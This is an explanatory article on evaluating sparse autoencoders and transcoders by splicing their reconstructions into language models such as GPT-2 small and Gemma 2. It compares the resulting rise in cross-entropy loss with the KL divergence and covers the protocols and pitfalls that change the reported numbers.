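# Measuring sparse autoencoders and transcoders by the loss and KL divergence they cause when substituted into a language model

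## Language-model loss, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train to imitate one part of a language model. Each takes a vector from inside the model, converts it into a short list of active "features", and uses that list to compute a vector that should match one of the model's own. They are attractive because a feature often has a recognisable subject, whereas a single neuron in a language model tends to fire on many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that responds most to word fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which come from Polish and other European surnames.

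A readable list of features is of little use if it omits information the model uses. The standard check is to substitute the sparse autoencoder's or transcoder's output into the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers report the result as a rise in cross-entropy loss, a KL divergence, or both.

### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The model produces one such distribution at every position, using only the tokens up to that position, so a passage of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 predictions to score.

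The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum of the embedding and these additions the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream.

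A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Leaving out normalisation steps, a layer does this:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, an "unembedding" matrix turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

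$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$.

Any vector along this route is an activation. Researchers mostly train SAEs on three kinds: the residual stream after a layer, the output of an MLP, and the output of attention. A site is one of these at a given layer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a change at one site becomes part of the input to every later layer and can affect the logits.

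### Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss scores the next-token distribution against the token that actually came next. At a single position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{true token})$$

With the natural logarithm, loss is measured in nats. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.386$ nats. The loss falls to 0.693 nats at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at a probability of 1. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 6.908 nats when the true token has a probability of 0.001. The loss on a body of text is the average over all its positions.

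Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured an average loss of 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small on their evaluation text. Since $e^{-3.139}$ is about 0.043, the model gave the true token a probability of about 4.3% in the geometric mean. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a much higher loss of 10.82 nats. No model reaches zero loss, because text can't be fully predicted from what precedes it. Replacing part of GPT-2 small with a perfect imitation would still leave a loss of 3.139, so the useful measure of a replacement is how much it raises the loss above that.

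KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions with each other and needs no true token. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary,

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. If tokens are drawn from $P$, it is the average extra loss, in nats per token, from predicting with $Q$ instead of $P$.

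KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $KL(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.511 nats and $KL(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.368 nats. Papers on SAEs use different orders. Braun and colleagues put the altered model's distribution first in their formula, while *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) puts the original model's first. In the sections that follow, the original model's distribution comes first.

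### Two kinds of replacement, one difference

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list of non-negative numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the output $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the columns whose features are active, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The number of features (the SAE's width) is usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Braun and colleagues gave their GPT-2 small SAEs 46,080 features for a 768-entry residual stream, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.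 Many papers call features "latents" to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts the model actually uses.

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the list to zero. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and were trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the type Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma models, learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero.

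A transcoder has the same two equations. It reads the input of an MLP layer, $x_{\text{mid}}$, and its output is an estimate $\hat{y}$ of what that MLP would have produced. Side by side, the training losses show where the two part ways:

$$\text{SAE:} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

$$\text{Transcoder:} \quad \|\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

$S(f)$ is a penalty that grows with the amount of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. TopK versions can drop the penalty because $k$ already fixes the number of active features. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of the MLP it imitates. Dunefsky and colleagues describe this as the only difference between them. Some later designs also add a component, such as the "skip transcoders" of McDougall and colleagues, which include a direct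 linear path from input to output so that the features don't have to represent whatever the MLP does linearly.

A good score would mean something different for a transcoder than for an SAE. An SAE at an MLP's output receives the vector it has to produce, and the original MLP still does the computing. A transcoder receives only the MLP's input and must compute the output itself, so it replaces the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders for this reason. With an SAE on either side of an MLP, researchers tracing how an early feature causes a later one still have to work through the MLP's thousands of neurons, and their findings hold only for the inputs they tried. With a transcoder, they can read part of the connection directly from the weights.

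SAEs and transcoders are similar enough for testing purposes to share a name. Here, "replacement" means either one when its output takes the place of the model's own activation.

### Reconstruction error, L0 and the tradeoff between them

The first term of each training loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the true activation and the replacement's output. Activations are far larger at some sites than at others, so raw errors are hard to compare. Papers therefore often divide the reconstruction error by the error from always outputting the average activation. The result, called the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a replacement that does no better than the average. "99% of variance explained" corresponds to a value of 0.01.

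L0 is the average number of features active on a token. One of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had an L0 of 69.4, out of about 26,000 features that ever activated. Gradient descent cannot lower a count directly, so researchers trained early SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 norm) instead. Gao and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, this penalty pushes every active feature towards zero, including those that ought to be strong.

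Allowing more active features, and so a higher L0, can reduce reconstruction error, but it leaves more features to interpret for each token. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation. For example, 768 independent directions are enough to write any vector of 768 entries exactly. A single pair of L0 and reconstruction error values is therefore weak evidence of whether a training method is good. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, follows the usual practice of fixing the width, training several SAEs with different penalty weights, and plotting fidelity against L0. One method is better than another if it has better fidelity at the same L0.

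The width has to stay fixed because wider SAEs reconstruct better at equal L0. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation. It would sit at the best possible point on the plot even though it had found no structure.

### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

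Squared error weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, which may not match how much later layers depend on it. Suppose an activation has two components, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and a replacement copies the large one exactly and drops the small one. It leaves only 1/101 of the variance unexplained, about 1%. That error is the same whether later layers use only the large component, in which case the replacement does no harm, or only the small one, in which case it removes everything they use.

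Real activations can be more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction. An SAE can therefore score almost perfectly while missing much of the variance in other directions, though these figures alone don't establish that the model needs that variance.

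Braun and colleagues argue more generally that training an SAE on squared error does not push it to use its limited number of features for what matters to the model's output. Wider SAEs tend to split one feature into several more specific ones, each covering a smaller share of the data, and the split can lower the error even where the distinctions don't affect the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why Marks and colleagues found in 2024 that a significant part of some features' effect on a model's behaviour ran through the reconstruction error. If so, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture includes information the model uses.

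Researchers can instead judge the replacement's errors by their effect on the model's predictions after passing through its later layers. In a procedure called splicing, they run the model on ordinary text, overwrite the activation at one site with the replacement's output, and continue the computation from there. The loss rise is the spliced model's loss minus the original model's loss on the same tokens. The average of KL(original ‖ spliced) over positions measures how far the predictions have moved.

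For the SAE with an L0 of 69.4, Braun and colleagues report a loss rise of 0.145 nats. GPT-2 small's loss went from 3.139 to 3.284, and the typical probability of the true token fell from about 4.3% to about 3.7%. Three questions come with any such figure:

- How large is the damage? The answer can depend on the site and the text, and on whether one looks at the loss or at the whole distribution.
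- On what scale should one read it? A number like 0.145 has no obvious verdict attached. Researchers have compared it with the damage from deleting the activation outright, and with the loss of a model trained on less compute.
- What does a small value prove? Predictions could survive a replacement whose features correspond to nothing in the model. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025), regard a good curve of fidelity against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

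## Substituting a reconstruction into the forward pass

A figure like 0.145 nats comes from running the same text through the model twice, once without the replacement and once with it. The model's weights stay fixed. Instead of generating text, the model receives the true tokens at every position in both runs, so each prediction in the second run can be compared with the one at the same position in the first.

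### The procedure

Take a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a site, such as the MLP output at layer 8. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the sequence and store its logits at every position. The softmax turns them into next-token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_n$.
2. Start a second run on the same sequence. When the computation reaches the site, write the replacement's output over the model's own activation at each position.
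3. Let every later layer compute as usual from the overwritten values, and store the new logits, which give distributions $q_1, \dots, q_n$.
4. Compare the two sets of predictions position by position, and average over all $N$ scored positions in the evaluation text.

$$\text{loss rise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{p_i(t_{i+1})}{q_i(t_{i+1})}$$

$$\text{KL divergence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v p_i(v) \ln \frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

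Both numbers can be calculated from the stored logits, so getting the second takes almost no extra computation. The whole test also takes little compute. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues ran a set of basic metrics that includes this test in about nine minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card (an NVIDIA RTX 3090), using SAEs with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

In step 3, errors can spread to later positions as well as later layers. At position 50, later attention layers also use information from positions 1 to 49, where the test has replaced the activations too. A bad prediction can therefore come from a bad reconstruction many tokens earlier.

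### Three ways to make the swap

With the layer equations from the previous section, the three common cases look like this:

$$\text{SAE on the residual stream:} \quad x_{\text{next}} \leftarrow \text{SAE}(x_{\text{next}})$$

$$\text{SAE on the MLP output:} \quad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{SAE}(\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

$$\text{Transcoder:} \quad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

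When an SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, no other path carries information from earlier layers to later ones. The active features must encode all the information accumulated at a position, including which token is there, or the later layers lose it.

An SAE on the MLP output has less to reconstruct, because the model adds the original $x_{\text{mid}}$ to the SAE's output. A transcoder's output takes the same place in that sum, so Dunefsky and colleagues chose MLP-output SAEs as the fair comparison for transcoders.

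The equations simplify real models slightly. Pythia models, a family of open research models, compute attention and the MLP in parallel, so a Pythia transcoder takes $x_{\text{pre}}$ as input instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$. Most transformers also rescale the vector just before the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the rescaled vector, so feeding them the raw residual stream produces meaningless output.

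Gemma 2 applies a further rescaling at the end of each attention and MLP block. Lieberum and colleagues placed their MLP SAEs after this rescaling, so the SAE's output is exactly what the model adds to the residual stream. They placed their attention SAEs earlier, on the joined outputs of the attention heads, so any error is still multiplied by a matrix and rescaled before it reaches the stream.

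### Choices that change the number

Two groups can follow the same four steps on the same SAE and report different loss rises. These are the main settings in four evaluations:

| Evaluation | Text | Context length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | OpenWebText (web pages) | 128 | 3.2 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | 1,024 | about 2.1 million |
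| McDougall and colleagues | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text | 1,024 | about 2.1 million |
| *SAEBench* | OpenWebText | 128 | about 410,000 |

Layer numbers can mislead. Lieberum and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), which works with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, states explicitly that its intervention replaces the output of the zero-indexed block 20. Splicing an SAE in one layer too early or too late gives it activations it wasn't trained on, and the resulting rise in loss reflects the indexing error.

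**Positions and special tokens.** The usual test overwrites every position. Overwriting one position at a time would isolate the damage from that position's error, but it would take a separate run for each position. Lieberum and colleagues excluded special tokens (the markers for the start and end of a text, and the padding that fills out short sequences) from both SAE training and the scoring average. *SAEBench* masks them for every SAE because some existing SAEs were not trained on them.

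A poor reconstruction can affect the measured loss or KL divergence even if its position is left out of the average. If a researcher overwrites the start-of-text activation but ignores the prediction at that position, later layers can still read the bad vector from every other position, which makes the scored predictions worse. A write-up should therefore state which positions the test overwrites and which it scores. The same issue arises in chat models with the fixed tokens that open a user's turn. The activations at these tokens have much larger norms than the rest, and Lieberum and colleagues excluded them when training SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

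Short contexts probably make a replacement look slightly better than it is, because the first few tokens are easier to reconstruct and make up a larger share of a short context. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first tokens. It is nearly flat after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs, peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly for MLP SAEs, and levels off more slowly for residual-stream SAEs. The increase in loss also seemed slightly lower over the first few tokens, though the measurements were noisy. The first ten tokens make up about 8% of a 128-token context and 1% of a 1,024-token one.

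The rise in loss also depends on the text, so a single average on English web text would miss differences between kinds of text. When Lieberum and colleagues repeated their test on parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, loss rose least on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, which holds European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect that the SAEs did badly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English.

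Lieberum and colleagues also tested SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs did less well on variance explained, and the researchers suggest this is because chat training adds some new features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, an SAE could miss much of what chat training added and still raise the loss only slightly on chat text.

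**Input scaling.** Activation sizes differ by orders of magnitude between sites, so many groups divide activations by a constant $c$ before training, which gives them a mean squared norm of 1. The spliced model needs activations at their original size. One can rescale on the way in and out, or build the constant into the weights after training, as both Lieberum and colleagues and *SAEBench* do. For a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE it is enough to multiply the encoder bias, the thresholds and the decoder bias by $c$. The feature strengths then come out $c$ times larger, and so does the output:

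$$W_{\text{dec}}\,(c f) + c\, b_{\text{dec}} = c\,(W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}) = c\,\hat{x}_{\text{scaled}}$$

The decoder bias can cause a similar error. Some SAEs subtract it from the activation before encoding. The Gemma Scope SAEs did this during training, but their released weights already include the subtraction, so a user who subtracts the bias again will encode the wrong vector.

Numerical precision seems to matter less. Lieberum and colleagues compared 32-bit arithmetic with bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and found a negligible difference in their curves of loss increase against L0. Very small effects call for more caution, because bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* uses 16 bits for most of the model, 32 for the output layer and, when measuring reconstruction error, 64 for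 the SAE's decoding.

**Number of tokens.** Scoring both models on the same tokens removes much of the noise, since a hard passage is hard for both. The remaining noise comes from variation in the per-token differences. If those differences had a standard deviation of 1 nat, 410,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of about 0.0016 nats, and 2.1 million would give 0.0007. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real errors are larger, but an overall average is still fairly precise. Averages at a single position are much noisier, because 2,048 sequences give only 2,048 measurements at each position, for a standard error of about 0.022 nats on the same assumption. That may be why the position-by-position loss increases in Gemma Scope were so noisy.

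### Adding the error back

In many experiments, researchers keep the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, and write $\hat{x} + \varepsilon$ at the site. This sum equals $x$, so every later layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the loss increase and KL divergence are both zero, apart from rounding. They would also be zero for an SAE with random weights, so a spliced model that includes the error term gives no evidence about how good the SAE is.

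The term is useful once someone edits the features. If an experimenter switches a feature off, and the SAE's output changes from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}'$, the model receives

$$\hat{x}' + \varepsilon = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x})$$

which is the original activation plus only the intended change. *SAEBench* uses this arrangement in several of its tests so that a large reconstruction error doesn't swamp the effect of the edit. It leaves the term out of one test, which tries to change a single fact about an entity (making the model place Paris in Japan, say) without disturbing others, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

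A transcoder's error term is $\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) - \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}})$. Computing it requires running the original MLP, so a model with this term restored still needs the MLP.

### Replacing several layers at once

Most published increases in loss come from substituting a reconstruction at one site. When researchers substitute reconstructions at many layers, they have to decide what input each SAE or transcoder receives, and there are three main protocols.

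In the **single-layer** protocol, each run uses only one replacement. A model with 12 layers needs 12 spliced runs, which give 12 loss rises. Their average describes a typical replacement, but their sum need not equal the loss rise from using all 12 replacements together.

In the **clean-input** protocol, all the replacements are active in one run, but each encoder reads the activation that the original model had at that point. In the **error-propagating** protocol, each encoder reads whatever the spliced model has produced so far, including the errors of earlier replacements. For transcoders, with $x_{\text{mid}}$ from the original run and $\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}}$ from the spliced run, the difference is

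$$\text{clean-input:} \quad \tilde{x}_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_{\text{mid}} + \text{TC}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

$$\text{error-propagating:} \quad \tilde{x}_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_{\text{mid}} + \text{TC}(\tilde{x}_{\text{mid}})$$

Suppose the first transcoder's error moves the next MLP's input from 12.0 to 12.1 along some direction, and a feature in the second transcoder switches on above 12.05. The feature correctly stays off when the second transcoder is substituted alone, but it switches on when both are substituted, adding a new error to the first transcoder's.

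Only the error-propagating protocol tests a set of transcoders as a replacement for the model's MLPs, because the clean-input protocol needs the original model running alongside to supply the inputs. The clean-input protocol is still useful for separating the errors each transcoder makes on clean inputs from those caused by errors already in its input.

The clean-input protocol is almost useless for SAEs on the residual stream, because each SAE overwrites the whole stream with a reconstruction of the original activation, which removes the error from every earlier splice. If the test overwrites all positions, the result is identical to splicing in the last SAE alone.

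A multi-layer score should be reported with its substitution protocol, and the protocol used in training also matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that replacements trained end to end handle a mismatch between training and evaluation protocols less well than the paper's own method, which decomposes a model's weights.

### From the first tests to Gemma Scope 2

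*SAEBench* traces SAEs for language models to two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Both groups used the splicing test, putting reconstructed activations back into a model and looking at its predictions. Earlier that year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had done something similar with single neurons. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what a neuron responds to and predict the neuron's activations from that explanation. They then replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and checked how much the model's output changed.

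By 2024 the test was standard, and Dunefsky and colleagues used it to find out whether transcoders raise a model's loss more than SAEs do. They trained both on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions (24,576 for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for the largest model). They used the same 60 million tokens, in the same order, to train every SAE and transcoder. For each model they trained several SAEs and several transcoders with different sparsity penalties, then plotted the spliced model's loss against L0, with the original model's loss as the best case and the loss after mean-ablating the MLP output as the worst.

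At matched L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. Transcoders have the harder task, which makes this result stronger.

Dunefsky and colleagues chose a transcoder and an SAE with nearly equal fidelity and sparsity at layer 15 of Pythia-410M to compare how readable their features were. The model's loss was 3.35 nats with the transcoder (L0 44.04) and 3.36 nats with the SAE (L0 47.85). These are total losses of the spliced models, so they show how close the two were but not how much either one raised the loss. The SAE reconstructs the MLP's input instead of its output.

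The main weakness of the comparison is that Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for the SAEs as well. They acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

Lieberum and colleagues later got the opposite ordering on Gemma 2 2B, where their transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. The two studies differ in the model, the activation function and the tuning, so it's hard to know which difference explains the conflicting results. Together they make it plausible that transcoders can come close to SAEs in fidelity, but they don't support a general ranking.

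The effect of site is clearer in the Gemma Scope releases. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, even though the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same ordering in the newer Gemma 3 models using the same protocol.

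It is unsurprising that residual-stream SAEs tend to raise the loss more than MLP-output SAEs, because one MLP's output is usually a small part of the stream. Whether an SAE reconstructs the MLP's output or the stream just after it, an error $e$ leaves the next layer with $x_{\text{next}} + e$, so the same error raises the loss by the same amount at either site. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100, the MLP's output has a variance of 4, and each SAE leaves 10% unexplained. The stream's SAE then adds an error with a variance of 10, and the MLP's SAE adds one with a variance of 0.4, which is 25 times smaller. Lieberum and colleagues offer essentially this explanation as a conjecture. A residual-stream SAE may raise the loss more than an MLP SAE even if it is better trained, so loss rises from different sites can't be used to rank SAEs.

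Both Gemma Scope papers present their loss rises as curves over many SAEs. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) gives specific numbers for Gemma Scope reconstructions spliced into Gemma 2 2B, measured on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. Loss rose by 0.8631 nats in the base model, which cuts the typical probability of the true token to about 42% of its original value, and by 0.8860 nats in the chat model. Because the difference of 0.023 nats is small compared with either rise, Farrell, Lau and Conmy conclude that SAEs trained on the base model carry over to the chat model.

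A rise of 0.86 is about six times the 0.145 that Braun and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small, but the two figures come from different models and SAEs, and neither can be treated as typical of its method. New SAE suites continue to appear, including Qwen-Scope (May 2026), which *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites. The file name of one Qwen-Scope SAE, for the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, gives its width as 32,000 and its L0 as 100. Readers can compare loss rises only if each is reported with the SAE's width and L0, the layer, and the evaluation text.

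## The rise in next-token loss and the KL divergence compared

The loss rise and the KL divergence are both averages of the log-ratio $\ln(p/q)$, where $p$ is a token's probability in the original model and $q$ is its probability in the spliced one. At each position in the text, the loss rise uses the log-ratio of only the token that came next, while the KL divergence uses the log-ratios of all possible next tokens, weighted by $p$. The two averages are often close but can differ, and researchers disagree about which is the better test of a replacement.

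### The identity that links them

Take a single context, and let $d$ be the true distribution of next tokens, meaning how often each token would follow that context in an unlimited supply of similar text. Nobody can observe $d$ directly, because most long contexts occur only once. The expected loss rise at that position is

$$\sum_v d_v(-\ln q_v) - \sum_v d_v(-\ln p_v) = \sum_v d_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

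The KL divergence has the same form with $p$ in place of $d$, so subtracting it gives

$$\text{expected loss rise} - KL = \sum_v (d_v - p_v)\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The difference is zero if $d = p$, that is, if the original model's probabilities match the true frequencies in every context. No real model meets that condition, but the averages over a body of text still agree if the model's errors, $d - p$, are uncorrelated with the log-ratios.

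A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see the two measures separate:

| Token | $p$ (original) | $q$ (spliced) | $\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 |

If the original model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the KL divergence is $0.3 \times 1.099 - 0.2 \times 0.693 = 0.191$ nats, whichever token comes next. The loss rise is 0 if the next token is A, 1.099 if it is B and −0.693 if it is C. If the tokens follow this context with the frequencies the original model predicts, the loss rise averages 0.191, the same as the KL divergence. If they follow it with the frequencies the spliced model predicts, the loss rise averages −0.167, because the spliced model predicts this context better than the original.

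KL divergence can't be negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, the sum $\sum_v p_v \ln(q_v/p_v)$ is at most $\sum_v (q_v - p_v)$, which is zero, and the KL divergence is minus that first sum. The loss rise has no such floor, as another way of writing it makes plain:

$$\text{expected loss rise} = KL(d \,\|\, q) - KL(d \,\|\, p)$$

It is negative whenever the spliced distribution is closer to the truth than the original one.

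The loss rise and the KL divergence between the patched and the normal model are different measures, but people who work with SAEs have confused them. In the comments under Anders and Bloom's *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a reader asked whether the two were the same. Anders first thought they were subtly different, but agreed that they were equal after another reader argued that cross-entropy loss is a KL divergence, because the true distribution puts probability 1 on the token that actually came next. Each model's loss is indeed a divergence from the text, but the loss rise is the difference between two such divergences, not the divergence between the two models. When token A comes next in the example, the loss rise is 0 and the KL divergence is 0.191.

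The gap between the measures also depends on how large the change is. Suppose splicing adds $\delta_v$ to the logit of token $v$. Then $\ln(p_v/q_v)$ is $-\delta_v$ plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constant cancels because $d$ and $p$ both sum to 1:

$$\text{expected loss rise} - KL = \sum_v (p_v - d_v)\,\delta_v$$

The loss rise exceeds the KL divergence when the replacement raises the logits of tokens to which the original model gave too much probability. The difference between the two measures is proportional to the logit changes, while the KL divergence grows roughly with their square. Halving every logit change in the example cuts the difference from 0.358 to 0.179 nats and the KL divergence from 0.191 to 0.051 nats. For a very accurate replacement, the loss rise could therefore be several times the KL divergence, or negative.

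### How close they come on real text

The identity holds for any altered model, so measurements on quantised models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, are a useful check. The *Perplexity* documentation page of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, reports perplexity and KL divergence for versions of Llama 3 8B on the WikiText-2 test set. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so the rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the altered model's perplexity divided by the original's.

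| Version (size; original 15.0 GiB) | Loss rise (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 (8.0 GiB) | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| q6_K (6.1 GiB) | 0.0035 ± 0.0003 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| q4_K_M (4.6 GiB) | 0.0278 ± 0.0007 | 0.0313 | 91.9% |
| q2_K (3.0 GiB) | 0.448 ± 0.003 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

The two measures differ by less than 1% for the most damaged version and by about 11% for q4_K_M. For q8_0, the KL divergence is about three times the loss rise, but part of that divergence arises because llama.cpp rounds the original model's logits to 16-bit integers when it stores them. This rounding alone produces a KL divergence of 0.0006 for the unquantised model.

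The rise in loss can also be larger than the KL divergence. For the q4_K_M version of Llama 2 7B, the loss rose by 0.0141 nats and the KL divergence was 0.0127. When llama.cpp's developers compared two 16-bit formats of Llama 3 8B, the loss rose by 0.0004 and the KL divergence was 0.000025, about a sixteenth as large. These results fit the argument about linear and quadratic growth.

Braun and colleagues measured a loss rise of 0.145 nats for their GPT-2 small SAE. For Llama 3, the loss rise and the KL divergence are nearly equal in that range, so the SAE's KL divergence is probably of a similar size. This is only a guess, because the Llama 3 comparison involves rounding errors, and an SAE's errors may line up with the original model's mistakes in a way that rounding errors don't.

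### Whether a replacement should preserve every probability

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) argues for KL divergence over loss recovered, a score that divides the rise in loss by the rise caused by deleting the activation. His objection also applies to the rise in loss itself. A faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens, but the loss depends only on the probability of the true next token. He gives the example of a spliced model that assigns the correct token the same probability as before, while its other top tokens are all different. A loss-based score would be perfect even though the reconstruction is bad.

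The argument is decisive for a single position but much weaker for an average over many positions. Other tokens that the model considers plausible in one context do come next in similar contexts elsewhere, and the loss rise there reflects the change. In the three-token example, the loss rise does not show the damage when A comes next, but it still averages 0.191 if the model is calibrated. The average can hide a large change in the distribution only if the change correlates with the original model's errors.

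Anders and Bloom spliced residual-stream SAEs into GPT-2 small and tested it on 1,000 questions from Lambada, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. The SAE errors raised the log-probability of the correct answer on some questions and lowered it on others, and the direction could change from layer to layer for the same question. On some questions the loss rose because the correct answer became less probable, yet the spliced model got it right where the original had not. This happened because the answers that the original preferred had lost even more probability.

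A commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that SAEs should be so faithful to the original model. The commenter argued that if the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the spliced model does, the difference is probably behaviour worth explaining, but that changes on other tokens may be random noise that researchers are better off ignoring. The commenter was torn, though, and agreed that one might want to explain cases where the model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong.

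Gurnee answered that KL divergence already ignores most changes to tokens that the original model gave low probability. If a token's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, its term in the KL divergence is 0.00023 nats if it started at 0.0001 and 1.15 nats if it started at 0.5. A squared distance between log-probabilities would count the two changes equally. Gurnee also accepted that researchers need baselines to judge how much change is noise, and he used random perturbations of the same size as the SAE's error.

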